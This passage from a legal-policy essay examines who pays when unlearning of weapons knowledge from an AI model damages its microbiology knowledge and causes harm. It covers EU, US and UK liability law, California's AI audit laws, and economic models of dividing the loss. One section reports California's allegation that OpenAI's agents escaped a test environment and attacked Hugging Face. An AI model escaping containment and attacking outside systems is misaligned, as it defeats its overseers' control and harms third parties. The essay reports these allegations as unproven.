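A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so countries have to turn it into national law. The deadline for this one was 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany published its act on 27 October. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as complete, although Lithuania's parliament had adopted its act in June.

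Many other countries were likely to be late. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress by the summer. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, the technician would have to sue under existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite it.

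Results may differ even among countries that meet the deadline. The Directive generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules, but Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for the presumptions in complex cases. The claimant would have to face difficulties in proving the case, but not "excessive" ones. Reed Smith points out that the Directive doesn't expressly allow this.

### What the AI Act requires developers to tell builders

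The AI Act gives the technician no claim for compensation, but it could have helped to prevent the infection. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give builders enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and where the training data came from. The list doesn't include capabilities that the developer has removed or knowledge lost with them. A developer that knew its model had become unreliable on microbiology and didn't say so would be withholding a limitation. It is less clear whether the developer must look for such damage.

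The hospital laboratory company may not benefit from this duty at all. Developers are exempt from it if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=7.2\times10^{23}$$

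operations, about a fourteenth of that level. The company would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish. Builders who are owed documentation and don't receive it can complain to the EU's AI Office.

A company that modifies a model enough can take on the model developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. For the model above, that is $2.4\times10^{23}$ operations. Fine-tuning the model with three passes over 100 manuals of 50,000 words each would take about $10^{18}$ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the threshold. Under this test, the company would have no duties as the provider of a new model, even if its fine-tuning had restored the weapons knowledge.

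Separate duties apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Its suppliers must then agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. An assistant that only advises laboratory staff on handling cultures may not be high-risk, but it could become so if the company markets it for interpreting patients' samples, because it could then count as a diagnostic device.

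The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The delay also affects compensation, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Until the high-risk duties apply, a claimant can't rely on a breach of them to trigger this presumption.

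### What a certifying body owes

The Product Liability Directive doesn't make auditors liable for products they certify. The main European precedent on certifiers is *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), which the Court of Justice decided in 2017. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had made breast implants with industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the manufacturer's quality system under EU medical device law. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the silicone if it had inspected delivery notes and invoices.

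The Court held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also accepted that certification was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a certifier at fault must compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021 in a case other women had brought.

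No EU law gives an auditor's certificate that a model lacks weapons knowledge a role like the one TÜV Rheinland's certificate had, so courts would first have to find that the auditor owed a duty to people outside its contract. Even then, an auditor hired only to test for weapons knowledge could use *Schmitt* to argue that it had no duty to look for damage to the model's knowledge of microbiology. That argument would be much weaker if the auditor had ignored gibberish answers to ordinary virology questions in its own tests. The technician would also have a better claim than the laboratory company, because the Court based its reasoning on protecting patients' health, not the finances of businesses that rely on a certificate.

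## Who pays under American and British law

If the hospital were in California, the technician probably couldn't sue it, because workers' compensation insurance generally replaces employees' claims against their employer. She could still sue the laboratory company and the developer. The United States has no national equivalent of the EU's directive, so state law would decide her case. Much of that law comes from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarises these decisions in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to.

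### The technician's claim against the two companies

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book, but suggested that it might cover software that fails to do what it was designed for. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company proceed so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The advice about *Brucella* is hard to classify under that test. The technician relied on words, but the developer's decision to remove knowledge from the model may have produced them. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman may clarify the matter.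 PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation.

The laboratory company sold the finished assistant, so it is the easier target. The developer supplied only a component. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) makes a component's supplier liable in two situations:

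- The component was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

To use the first rule, the technician would have to show that the removal made the model defective, not just unsuitable for laboratories. The Restatement usually requires a reasonable alternative design, and she could propose the same removal with microbiology texts in the retain set. The developer might reply that Li and colleagues prepared such a set for RMU but left it out because the method worked better without it. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

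The second rule would rarely apply to a developer that only publishes weights. According to the Restatement's commentary, even technical advice isn't substantial participation by itself. A developer whose engineers fine-tuned the model on the company's manuals would be more likely to be liable, which gives developers some reason to avoid working closely with the builders who most need help.

### Liability for a careless seal of approval

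An auditor who certified the model didn't make or sell anything the technician used. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court considered a company in a similar position. Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor and was hurt. The shoes had the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine that told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Hanberry alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

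The court allowed her to sue for negligence and negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had lent its reputation to the sale for its own profit, so it owed buyers ordinary care in deciding what to endorse. But the court rejected her strict liability and warranty claims because Hearst had endorsed the general design, and those claims could have made it pay for one badly made pair of well-designed shoes. The ruling came before any trial, so it didn't establish that Hearst had been careless.

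*Hanberry* would help the technician most if the laboratory company had advertised the auditor's seal and she had relied on it. If she had never heard of the auditor, she could try section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which covers false information, given carelessly, that leads one person to endanger another. Either way, the auditor could answer that it had endorsed only the original weights, and only as lacking weapons knowledge. Similarly, someone who certified a shoe's grip could answer that they had not certified its heel, especially if another company had since replaced the heel.

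### The laboratory company's claim on a warranty

Suppose the laboratory company pays the technician $80,000 and loses another $400,000 in refunds and cancelled contracts. It can ask a court to make the developer bear a share of the $80,000, but in California only if the developer was itself liable to the technician. The $400,000 is purely economic loss, which American courts generally don't let a buyer recover from a product's maker through tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

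California's Supreme Court explained the rule in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965). Seely had bought a truck for his haulage business, and it bounced violently. The court reasoned that strict liability protects people from physical harm, while contract law governs a product's failure to meet a buyer's business needs. Seely still recovered his payments for the truck and his lost profits because the manufacturer had given him a written warranty.

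Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted in large part, a seller's statement of fact about the goods is an express warranty if it becomes part of "the basis of the bargain", even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". "We removed this model's knowledge of bioweapons" is a statement of fact, whereas "our model is safe" is probably opinion. A general "as is" clause can remove implied warranties, but it doesn't automatically cancel an express one. A court will read the clause and the express warranty as consistent if it reasonably can, and otherwise the warranty prevails.

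The laboratory company may have no warranty claim under the Code, because the Code's warranties bind sellers of goods and the developer gave away a file. Even a paying customer may have signed a contract stating that it contains the whole agreement, which can exclude earlier promises in a system card. The contract may also exclude liability for lost profits, and courts usually enforce such exclusions between businesses.

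The wording of the warranty also matters, because a warranty normally describes goods as the seller delivers them. If the developer promised that the model would not answer questions about bioweapons, that promise was true on delivery even if fine-tuning later revived the knowledge. But a promise that the weights no longer contained the knowledge would have been false from the start if unlearning had only suppressed it. Neither promise covers the bad advice about *Brucella*. The company would need a separate warranty for that, for example that the released model answers an agreed set of microbiology questions as well as the original did.

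### Careless statements to people outside the contract

Without a warranty, the company could sue for negligent misrepresentation. Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies to anyone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business dealings. The person suing must have been justified in relying on the information, and must belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to guide or knew the information would reach. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind.

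California adopted these limits for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992). Investors in Osborne Computer had relied on a clean audit shortly before the company failed. The court didn't want auditors to owe a duty of care to everyone who might read their reports, since one mistake could then bring claims far out of proportion to the auditor's fault. It limited negligence claims to the auditor's client and let only the group described in section 552 sue for negligent misrepresentation.

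A system card that anyone can download looks much like a published audit. The laboratory company could answer that the card has a section addressed to builders, and that the section is meant to guide their choice of model. This argument would be stronger if the company had described its product in an email and the developer had replied.

The company would also have to show that the developer made a false statement. In California, silence isn't enough for negligent misrepresentation, so the company may have no claim if the card never mentions collateral loss. But many cards include some statement about which capabilities the model kept. "General capabilities are unaffected" could be false and careless if the developer had checked only MMLU. The developer would reply that it told builders in the card to run their own tests, and that nobody could justifiably rely on the card for a model they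 had since fine-tuned and compressed.

States differ on when the rule against recovering economic loss bars this claim. Illinois, for example, makes an exception for claims against businesses that supply information to guide others, but not where the information merely accompanies a product. An independent auditor fits this exception better than a developer does.

Courts treat deliberate falsehood more severely. In *Robinson Helicopter Co. v. Dana Corp.* (2004), a supplier changed how it made helicopter clutches but kept issuing certificates that they met the original specification. California's Supreme Court allowed the helicopter maker to sue for fraud despite the economic loss rule, because the false certificates had exposed it to liability for accidents. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it certified that it had removed a capability when it knew the removal had failed.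 The main difficulty would be proving what the developer knew.

### How SB 813 changed

California considered giving developers of certified AI much stronger protection in court. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the 26 March version, which made certification a defence to claims for injury and property damage. The committee's amendments weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken due care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a later version centred on a state standards commission, without that presumption.

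| Version | Who would set or apply the standards | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general | A defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| Amendments of April 2025 | The same bodies | A presumption of due care, for developers only, which contrary evidence could defeat |
| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission and independent auditors | No benefit from passing an audit |
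| Signed 9 September 2026 | Auditors that a state agency has designated as experts | An audit is relevant evidence |

The Senate committee called the March 2025 defence "near total immunity". In its example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can't hold either company liable. The committee also thought the defence would discourage companies from examining certified products, because it might fail only if there was evidence that they knew of a danger. Under that rule, the laboratory company would have been legally safer if it hadn't asked its assistant about *Brucella*.

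Its other main objection was that the certifiers would compete for customers, which would tempt them to lower their standards, and that each would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier. Academics and other supporters answered that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies, and that independent experts could update safety standards faster.

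The presumption would probably have had much less effect than the original defence. A plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and under the amendment a developer would have lost the presumption once the court found admissible evidence against it.

Both houses approved the final text on 30 August 2026, after more than a year of further changes. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as signed. The law applies to lawsuits over a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI, so both the developer and the laboratory company could invoke it. If an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter", the fact that it took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

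This gives a certificate little legal force. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed meaningful standards. The clause also refers to whether an audit took place, not what it found, so a report warning of gaps that the developer then ignored could help the technician. An audit should matter less in a strict liability case, where care isn't the issue. In the hospital laboratory case, a court would still have to decide how relevant an audit of the original weights is to a fine-tuned, 4-bit model.

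The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill on 25 August, one day before its last amendment. It objected that the bill didn't specify who identifies a standard, by what process, or how a court should decide whether the standard fits the system. The enacted text doesn't specify these things either. The Alliance also feared that companies would buy audits purely to defend themselves in court, making a voluntary system compulsory in practice. It wanted the bill to state that the absence of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The law provides only that it creates no liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", and that nobody has to undergo an audit to operate in California.

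Large developers may face most of the pressure to buy audits. A court is unlikely to expect a company with twenty employees to spend the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even a limited audit.

### Who may audit, and what a report must contain

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. A law firm's guide on Mondaq sets out the law's rules. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may offer or conduct the audits it covers. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't review its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

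SB 813 lets the experts it designates, called independent verification organizations, charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided that payment doesn't depend on the result. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client, a problem that Brundage and colleagues identified.

Each report under AB 1405 must include the audit's scope, results, supporting documents and limitations, list the fixes needed for any deficiencies, and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must sign and date a compliance statement and keep the records for at least ten years. A builder should read the limitations first, because they ought to show whether anyone tested compressed or fine-tuned versions of the model. An auditor that violates the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

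These rules may not apply to a certificate that weapons knowledge has been removed from a model. They cover audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, and no California law appears to require a developer to remove such knowledge. If a large developer's published safety framework depends on the removal, an audit of that framework might include it. A test that a developer commissions only to reassure customers could fall outside the rules.

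On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. The guide gives two dates for opening the auditors' registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing these organizations inside frontier laboratories and having them verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The recommendations were also to cover a "kill switch" for frontier models and wider incident reporting.

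### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may show when a developer's public statements about safety can make it liable. The case concerns whether OpenAI kept its models under control during testing, not whether it removed a capability. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and calls these statements "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

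These allegations are unproven. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as replying that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, citing the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He also said that the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

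California relies on public nuisance law and on its unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the unfair competition law, the attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, but doesn't have to show that a particular customer relied on it and lost money. A court can order penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

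A victory for the state would therefore help builders only indirectly. A private company suing under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice, and can generally recover only what it paid the defendant. The laboratory company paid nothing for its model. But a ruling on what counts as misleading could affect other claims. OpenAI might argue that phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" are too vague to be true or false. Even if that argument succeeded, it would be little help to a developer that had published a specific claim, supported by test scores, that it had removed knowledge from its model.

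### Who may rely on a certificate in Britain

English law also limits auditors' liability to outsiders. In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then taken it over. Caparo claimed that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when the company had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. The law required the audit to help shareholders supervise management, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

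An adviser owes a duty if it knows that its statement will reach a particular person or an identifiable class, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that they are likely to rely on it. Foreseeing that somebody might rely on the accounts wasn't enough. An auditor that reports to a developer's board would usually owe the laboratory company no duty. The company would do better to write to the auditor before choosing the model, explain what it plans to build and ask for written confirmation that it may rely on the report.

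Even then, the auditor would be liable only for the kind of risk it had agreed to assess. Lord Hoffmann gave an example in a 1996 case about property valuations. A doctor carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound, and the mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have avoided. If he is injured in a way that has nothing to do with his knee, the doctor isn't liable. Similarly, an auditor that examined only weapons knowledge could argue that the wrong advice about *Brucella* was outside its task.

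As in America, physical injury makes a duty of care easier to establish. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, allegedly without noticing that its gearbox and propeller didn't match. The Court of Appeal held that he owed a duty to a passenger hurt when the aircraft crashed. The technician could cite this case against an auditor whose carelessness had endangered her, though she would still have to show that the audit was meant to protect her from that danger.

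A builder that signed a contract with the developer has a better claim. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, if the developer's false statement persuaded the builder to sign, the developer must pay for the resulting loss unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, which holds the test results. A clause excluding this liability must be reasonable. An American developer may avoid these rules by choosing Californian law to govern the contract.

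In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law, published a statement on liability for AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) summarises its theme as "established principles are enough". Under this approach, an NHS trust remains liable for harm from a defective AI diagnostic tool but may seek a contribution from the developer. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that, under the statement, developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on, would usually not be liable in negligence for uses that they couldn't foresee or that nobody had tested enough. Medical use of a general model is easy to foresee, so the dispute would probably be mainly about the laboratory company's own testing.

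### The proposal to treat software as a product

Britain already has strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Act was written for tangible goods. If the laboratory company sold the hospital a server with the assistant installed, the technician could argue that the whole machine was defective. If the hospital downloaded the assistant, she would probably have to prove negligence.

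The Law Commission's *Product liability* makes provisional proposals that would remove this difference. The Commission, which advises the government on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. The proposals would count software and AI systems as products, however the customer receives them, and clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. A court could presume a defect when proving it is exceptionally difficult, and the defendant could try to rebut the presumption. The proposals would keep the existing defences, including one like the EU's for undiscoverable defects, and update them for digital products.

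The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Until Parliament changes the law, a British technician injured by a downloaded assistant has a weaker claim than one in an EU country that has adopted the new directive.

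## How the loss should be divided

Once someone has compensated the technician, the developer and the laboratory company must settle how much each should pay. The law leaves much of this to the courts and the companies' contracts. Economists who study accident law would choose the division that does most to prevent future accidents at a reasonable cost.

### The least-cost test

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to minimise the harm from accidents plus the cost of preventing them. He suggested putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

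The test is harder to apply when both parties can reduce the harm, because if one bears the whole loss, the other has no financial reason to be careful. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* compares the two rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accident losses. A rule can also combine them, so that one party bears the loss unless the other was careless.

For AI, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites several studies that found developers tend to be the parties that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The companies that operate a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the gap between their knowledge and the developer's widens. But Trout is concerned with catastrophes, and a wrong answer about *Brucella* is the kind of ordinary failure that a builder can often find.

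Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would divide the loss by what each company chose, not by what prevention costs. A company would bear a larger share the more specifically its choices shaped the harmful output and the more foreseeable that kind of harm was. In the hospital laboratory case, the developer chose to remove knowledge of pathogens, and the builder chose to sell the model to people who handle them. A court wouldn't have to estimate the cost of tests that nobody ran. But it may assign equal shares to two companies even when one could prevent the next accident at a much lower cost.

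### A worked case

Suppose the developer and one builder can each test for gaps in the model's knowledge of microbiology and fix any they find. The figures below are invented. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the average loss if one happens.

| Who tests | Cost of tests | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Developer only | $60,000 | $200,000 | $260,000 |
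| Builder only | $30,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 |
| Both | $90,000 | $50,000 | $140,000 |

The builder can prevent the loss at a lower cost than the developer can, but the total cost is lowest when both companies test. If the builder bears the whole loss, the developer has no reason to test, and the total cost is $180,000. It is $260,000 if the developer bears the whole loss, because the builder then has no reason to test.

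Splitting the loss equally does no better than putting all of it on the builder. When the builder tests, the developer's own tests would cost $60,000 and reduce expected harm from $150,000 to $50,000. The developer bears only half of the harm, so testing would save it $50,000, which is less than the tests cost, and it doesn't test.

Some unequal splits do work. If the developer bears a share s of the loss, both companies test when

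$$s\times100{,}000>60{,}000\quad\text{and}\quad(1-s)\times150{,}000>30{,}000$$

The developer's share must therefore be between 60% and 80%. A court would need good estimates of every figure in the table to find that range, but it would probably have only rough guesses.

Another rule needs less information. The developer bears the loss unless the builder skipped tests that the two had agreed on, in which case the builder bears it. The builder can spend $30,000 on the tests or face at least $200,000 in expected harm, so it tests. The developer then faces $150,000 in expected harm if it doesn't test, or $110,000 in tests and remaining harm if it does, so it tests too. Their combined cost falls to $140,000. The court only has to find out whether the builder ran the agreed tests.

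The reverse rule, under which the builder bears the loss unless the developer skipped its agreed tests, would also get both to test. The better choice depends on what the agreed tests leave out, because whoever bears the remaining loss has a reason to do more than those tests require. The developer should usually bear that loss when removing the capability causes the damage, because it chooses the forget set and the removal method.

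These rules divide the loss between the companies. The technician should still be able to collect her full compensation from either of them, since she had no part in agreeing on the tests.

With ten builders, the developer still spends $60,000 on tests, while each builder spends $30,000 and faces the same expected harm as before.

| Rule | Total with one builder | Total with ten builders |
|---|---|---|
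| Builders bear everything | $180,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Developer bears everything | $260,000 | $2,060,000 |
| Equal split | $180,000 | $860,000 |
| Developer bears everything unless the builder skipped agreed tests | $140,000 | $860,000 |

The equal split now works, because testing saves the developer $50,000 per builder. Leaving the developer with no share of the loss also costs much more now. But this assumes that one round of testing serves all ten builders, as it might when testing for remaining weapons knowledge. If the builders work in ten different fields, the developer may need ten sets of questions to find the collateral loss, which would bring the calculation back close to the one for a single builder.

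### Rules that apply only to builders

A government could also require tests directly, and builders might seem the natural companies to regulate because they know what their products are for. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could make products less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings a product to safety level $\beta_0$, and a builder then raises it to $\beta_1$. They share revenue that increases with the final level. If they share it equally and the other constants are 1, their payoffs are

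$$U_{\text{developer}}=\tfrac12\beta_1-\beta_0^2,\qquad U_{\text{builder}}=\tfrac12\beta_1-(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Suppose the law requires the builder to reach at least 0.49. The developer stops investing in safety because it knows the builder will meet this requirement alone, which is still barely profitable for the builder. The builder nearly doubles its effort, yet the final product is slightly less safe than before. A minimum of 0.40 would reduce the final level to 0.40.

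Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, there is always some minimum that backfires when imposed on the builder alone, provided both companies receive part of the revenue. Suitable minimums for both companies can instead raise the final level. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the builder 1, the final level doubles, and each company's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have gained from a joint promise to do more, but without the rule neither could trust the other to keep it.

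In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares rules on builders alone to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. He cautions that the model doesn't show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes. The rules that backfire set minimums at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway.

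*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a rival model in which a stricter minimum for builders never reduces the developer's investment. One developer sells access to several competing builders, and accident rates fall as the companies collect more safety data. The developer may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. The builders would gain as a group from paying it to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately, so the extra payment doesn't happen.

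Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from builders to the developer changes only the access fee, because the developer passes on the cost. In the worked case, the division decides who tests because the developer and builder don't bargain, as Tsoy's companies can. If they could, under the equal split with one builder, the developer's tests would save the builder $50,000, so the builder could pay the developer $20,000 to run them and both would gain. But a company that downloads free weights has no fee to negotiate, and even a paying customer may be unable to tell whether the developer ran the tests. The legal division therefore matters most where there is no contract or where the quality of testing is hard to observe.

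### Who should bear each kind of failure

If the developer certified that it had removed weapons knowledge from a model, but the released weights still contained it, the developer should normally bear the loss, because it can test once for all builders and few of them could do the testing themselves. No test can prove that a capability is missing, which is a good reason for developers to certify less. If the developer states only that specialists failed to extract the knowledge in 300 attempts, a later successful attempt doesn't make the statement false, and a builder that accepted the stated risk should share the loss. An auditor should pay for careless work, but probably only up to a limit, because its fee from one developer can't cover losses in hundreds of products.

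**The capability returned after ordinary changes.** The developer should usually bear this loss because it chose a method that fine-tuning can undo. There is a case for making builders pay, since they make the changes. Hilbert would reduce the developer's liability when a later company strips out a model's safeguards, but a company that fine-tunes a model on laboratory manuals isn't trying to strip out anything. Compression to a common 4-bit format should be the developer's risk, since the developer can test each format once and publish the results. It can't test fine-tuning this way because only the builder has the training text. The developer should therefore bear the loss from fine-tuning unless the builder skipped an agreed retest, such as sending the fine-tuned model back for hazard tests.

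If a builder makes a change that the certificate clearly excludes and the dangerous capability returns, the builder should bear the loss, because it could have avoided the change or paid for new tests. But this rule would let developers escape liability by excluding everything. If an open-weight model's certificate lapses after any fine-tuning, it is of little use to most people who download the model. An exclusion should therefore shift the loss only if the developer stated it before the builder chose the model, described the change precisely, and left the model usable for the purposes it advertised. If an outsider deliberately restores the capability, that person is most to blame but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Whether the developer should then pay depends on how easily it could have foreseen and prevented the restoration.

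**The removal damaged useful knowledge before release.** The worked case fits this failure best, because the developer has the original model and the builder has the right questions. The developer could argue that it promised only to remove something, and that a laboratory company should have asked its own assistant about *Brucella*. The builder could answer that only the developer knew what it had removed. To account for both arguments, the combined rule has the builder send its questions and the developer run them on the original and altered models. The developer then bears any remaining loss from the removal. The builder bears the loss if it never sends questions, but it shouldn't lose its protection if the developer refuses to run them.

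A builder that downloads an open-weight model may have no contact with the developer, so a published warning has to take the place of an agreement. If the developer warned that the model might be unreliable on handling dangerous bacteria, and the builder didn't test for this, the builder should pay for the resulting damage. If the developer gave no warning, or one too broad to act on, it should pay for damage caused by flaws it could have found at reasonable cost.

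**The loss arose only in the builder's combination.** The builder chose the search tool and is the only company that can test it with the fine-tuned, compressed model, so it should bear most of these losses. Reed and colleagues argue against putting the whole burden on one company when the risk comes from an interaction. They would hold the regulated user, such as a hospital, mainly responsible, but also consider each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. These factors matter if the developer knew that hazardous text in a prompt could make its unlearned model fail on harmless questions. The developer could easily have warned builders, so it should bear the loss if it didn't.

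### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute proposed a law for American states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, that would put more of the loss on developers. It would treat frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Developers, distributors and companies that deploy a defective model would each be liable for the full loss if their conduct was a legal cause of it. A company that paid could then recover part of the money from the others.

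The bill might not cover the laboratory's model. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a bracketed figure that each state could change. It also covers anyone who controls a "frontier AI model", defined as one that can work in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause death or other serious harm if it operated without meaningful human control. A small model could meet that definition, but a developer might use its certificate to argue that the dangerous capabilities are gone and the bill doesn't apply. A court would then have to resolve the dispute over the certificate before deciding who pays.

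A developer would escape being treated as the manufacturer if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that this caused the harm. Substantial alterations don't include routine fine-tuning, connecting the model to a search tool, or any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". For an open-weight model, the last category could cover nearly any change a builder might make, even changes the certificate excluded. The builder would still be liable alongside the developer, but the developer would get less protection from stating precise limits in the certificate.

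Courts would divide the loss by considering each company's causal contribution, its part in creating the defect, its access to information and how close its actions were to the harm. The cost of preventing the harm isn't among the listed factors. Access to information would tend to increase the developer's share, which may help where an equal split gives the developer too little reason to test. But a court could easily choose a split outside the 60–80% range in the worked case, and the bill has no specific defence for a developer whose customer skipped agreed tests.

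The bill's rules on evidence and testing are more useful for builders. Courts would consider whether the developer tested foreseeable high-risk uses, including science with both harmful and peaceful uses, and whether companies retested after fine-tuning. Developers would have to keep test records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The bill would also void contract terms that make builders indemnify developers. If Tsoy is right, developers that charge for access could raise their fees instead.

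The bill would apply to new harm from models that developers released before it took effect. This provision does little to prevent accidents, because developers can still warn people about an old model but can't go back and test it better before release. Colorado took a narrower approach in 2026. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), its new law holds developers and deployers responsible in proportion to their fault in certain discrimination cases.

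### Liability caps for certified models

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, propose that a federal body certify developers' safety practices and that certified companies receive a cap on liability. They base the proposal on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for nuclear accidents in the United States to the insurance available to the industry. They think a cap would persuade developers to accept demanding standards voluntarily. They also point out that a cap limits compensation but not the harm an accident can cause.

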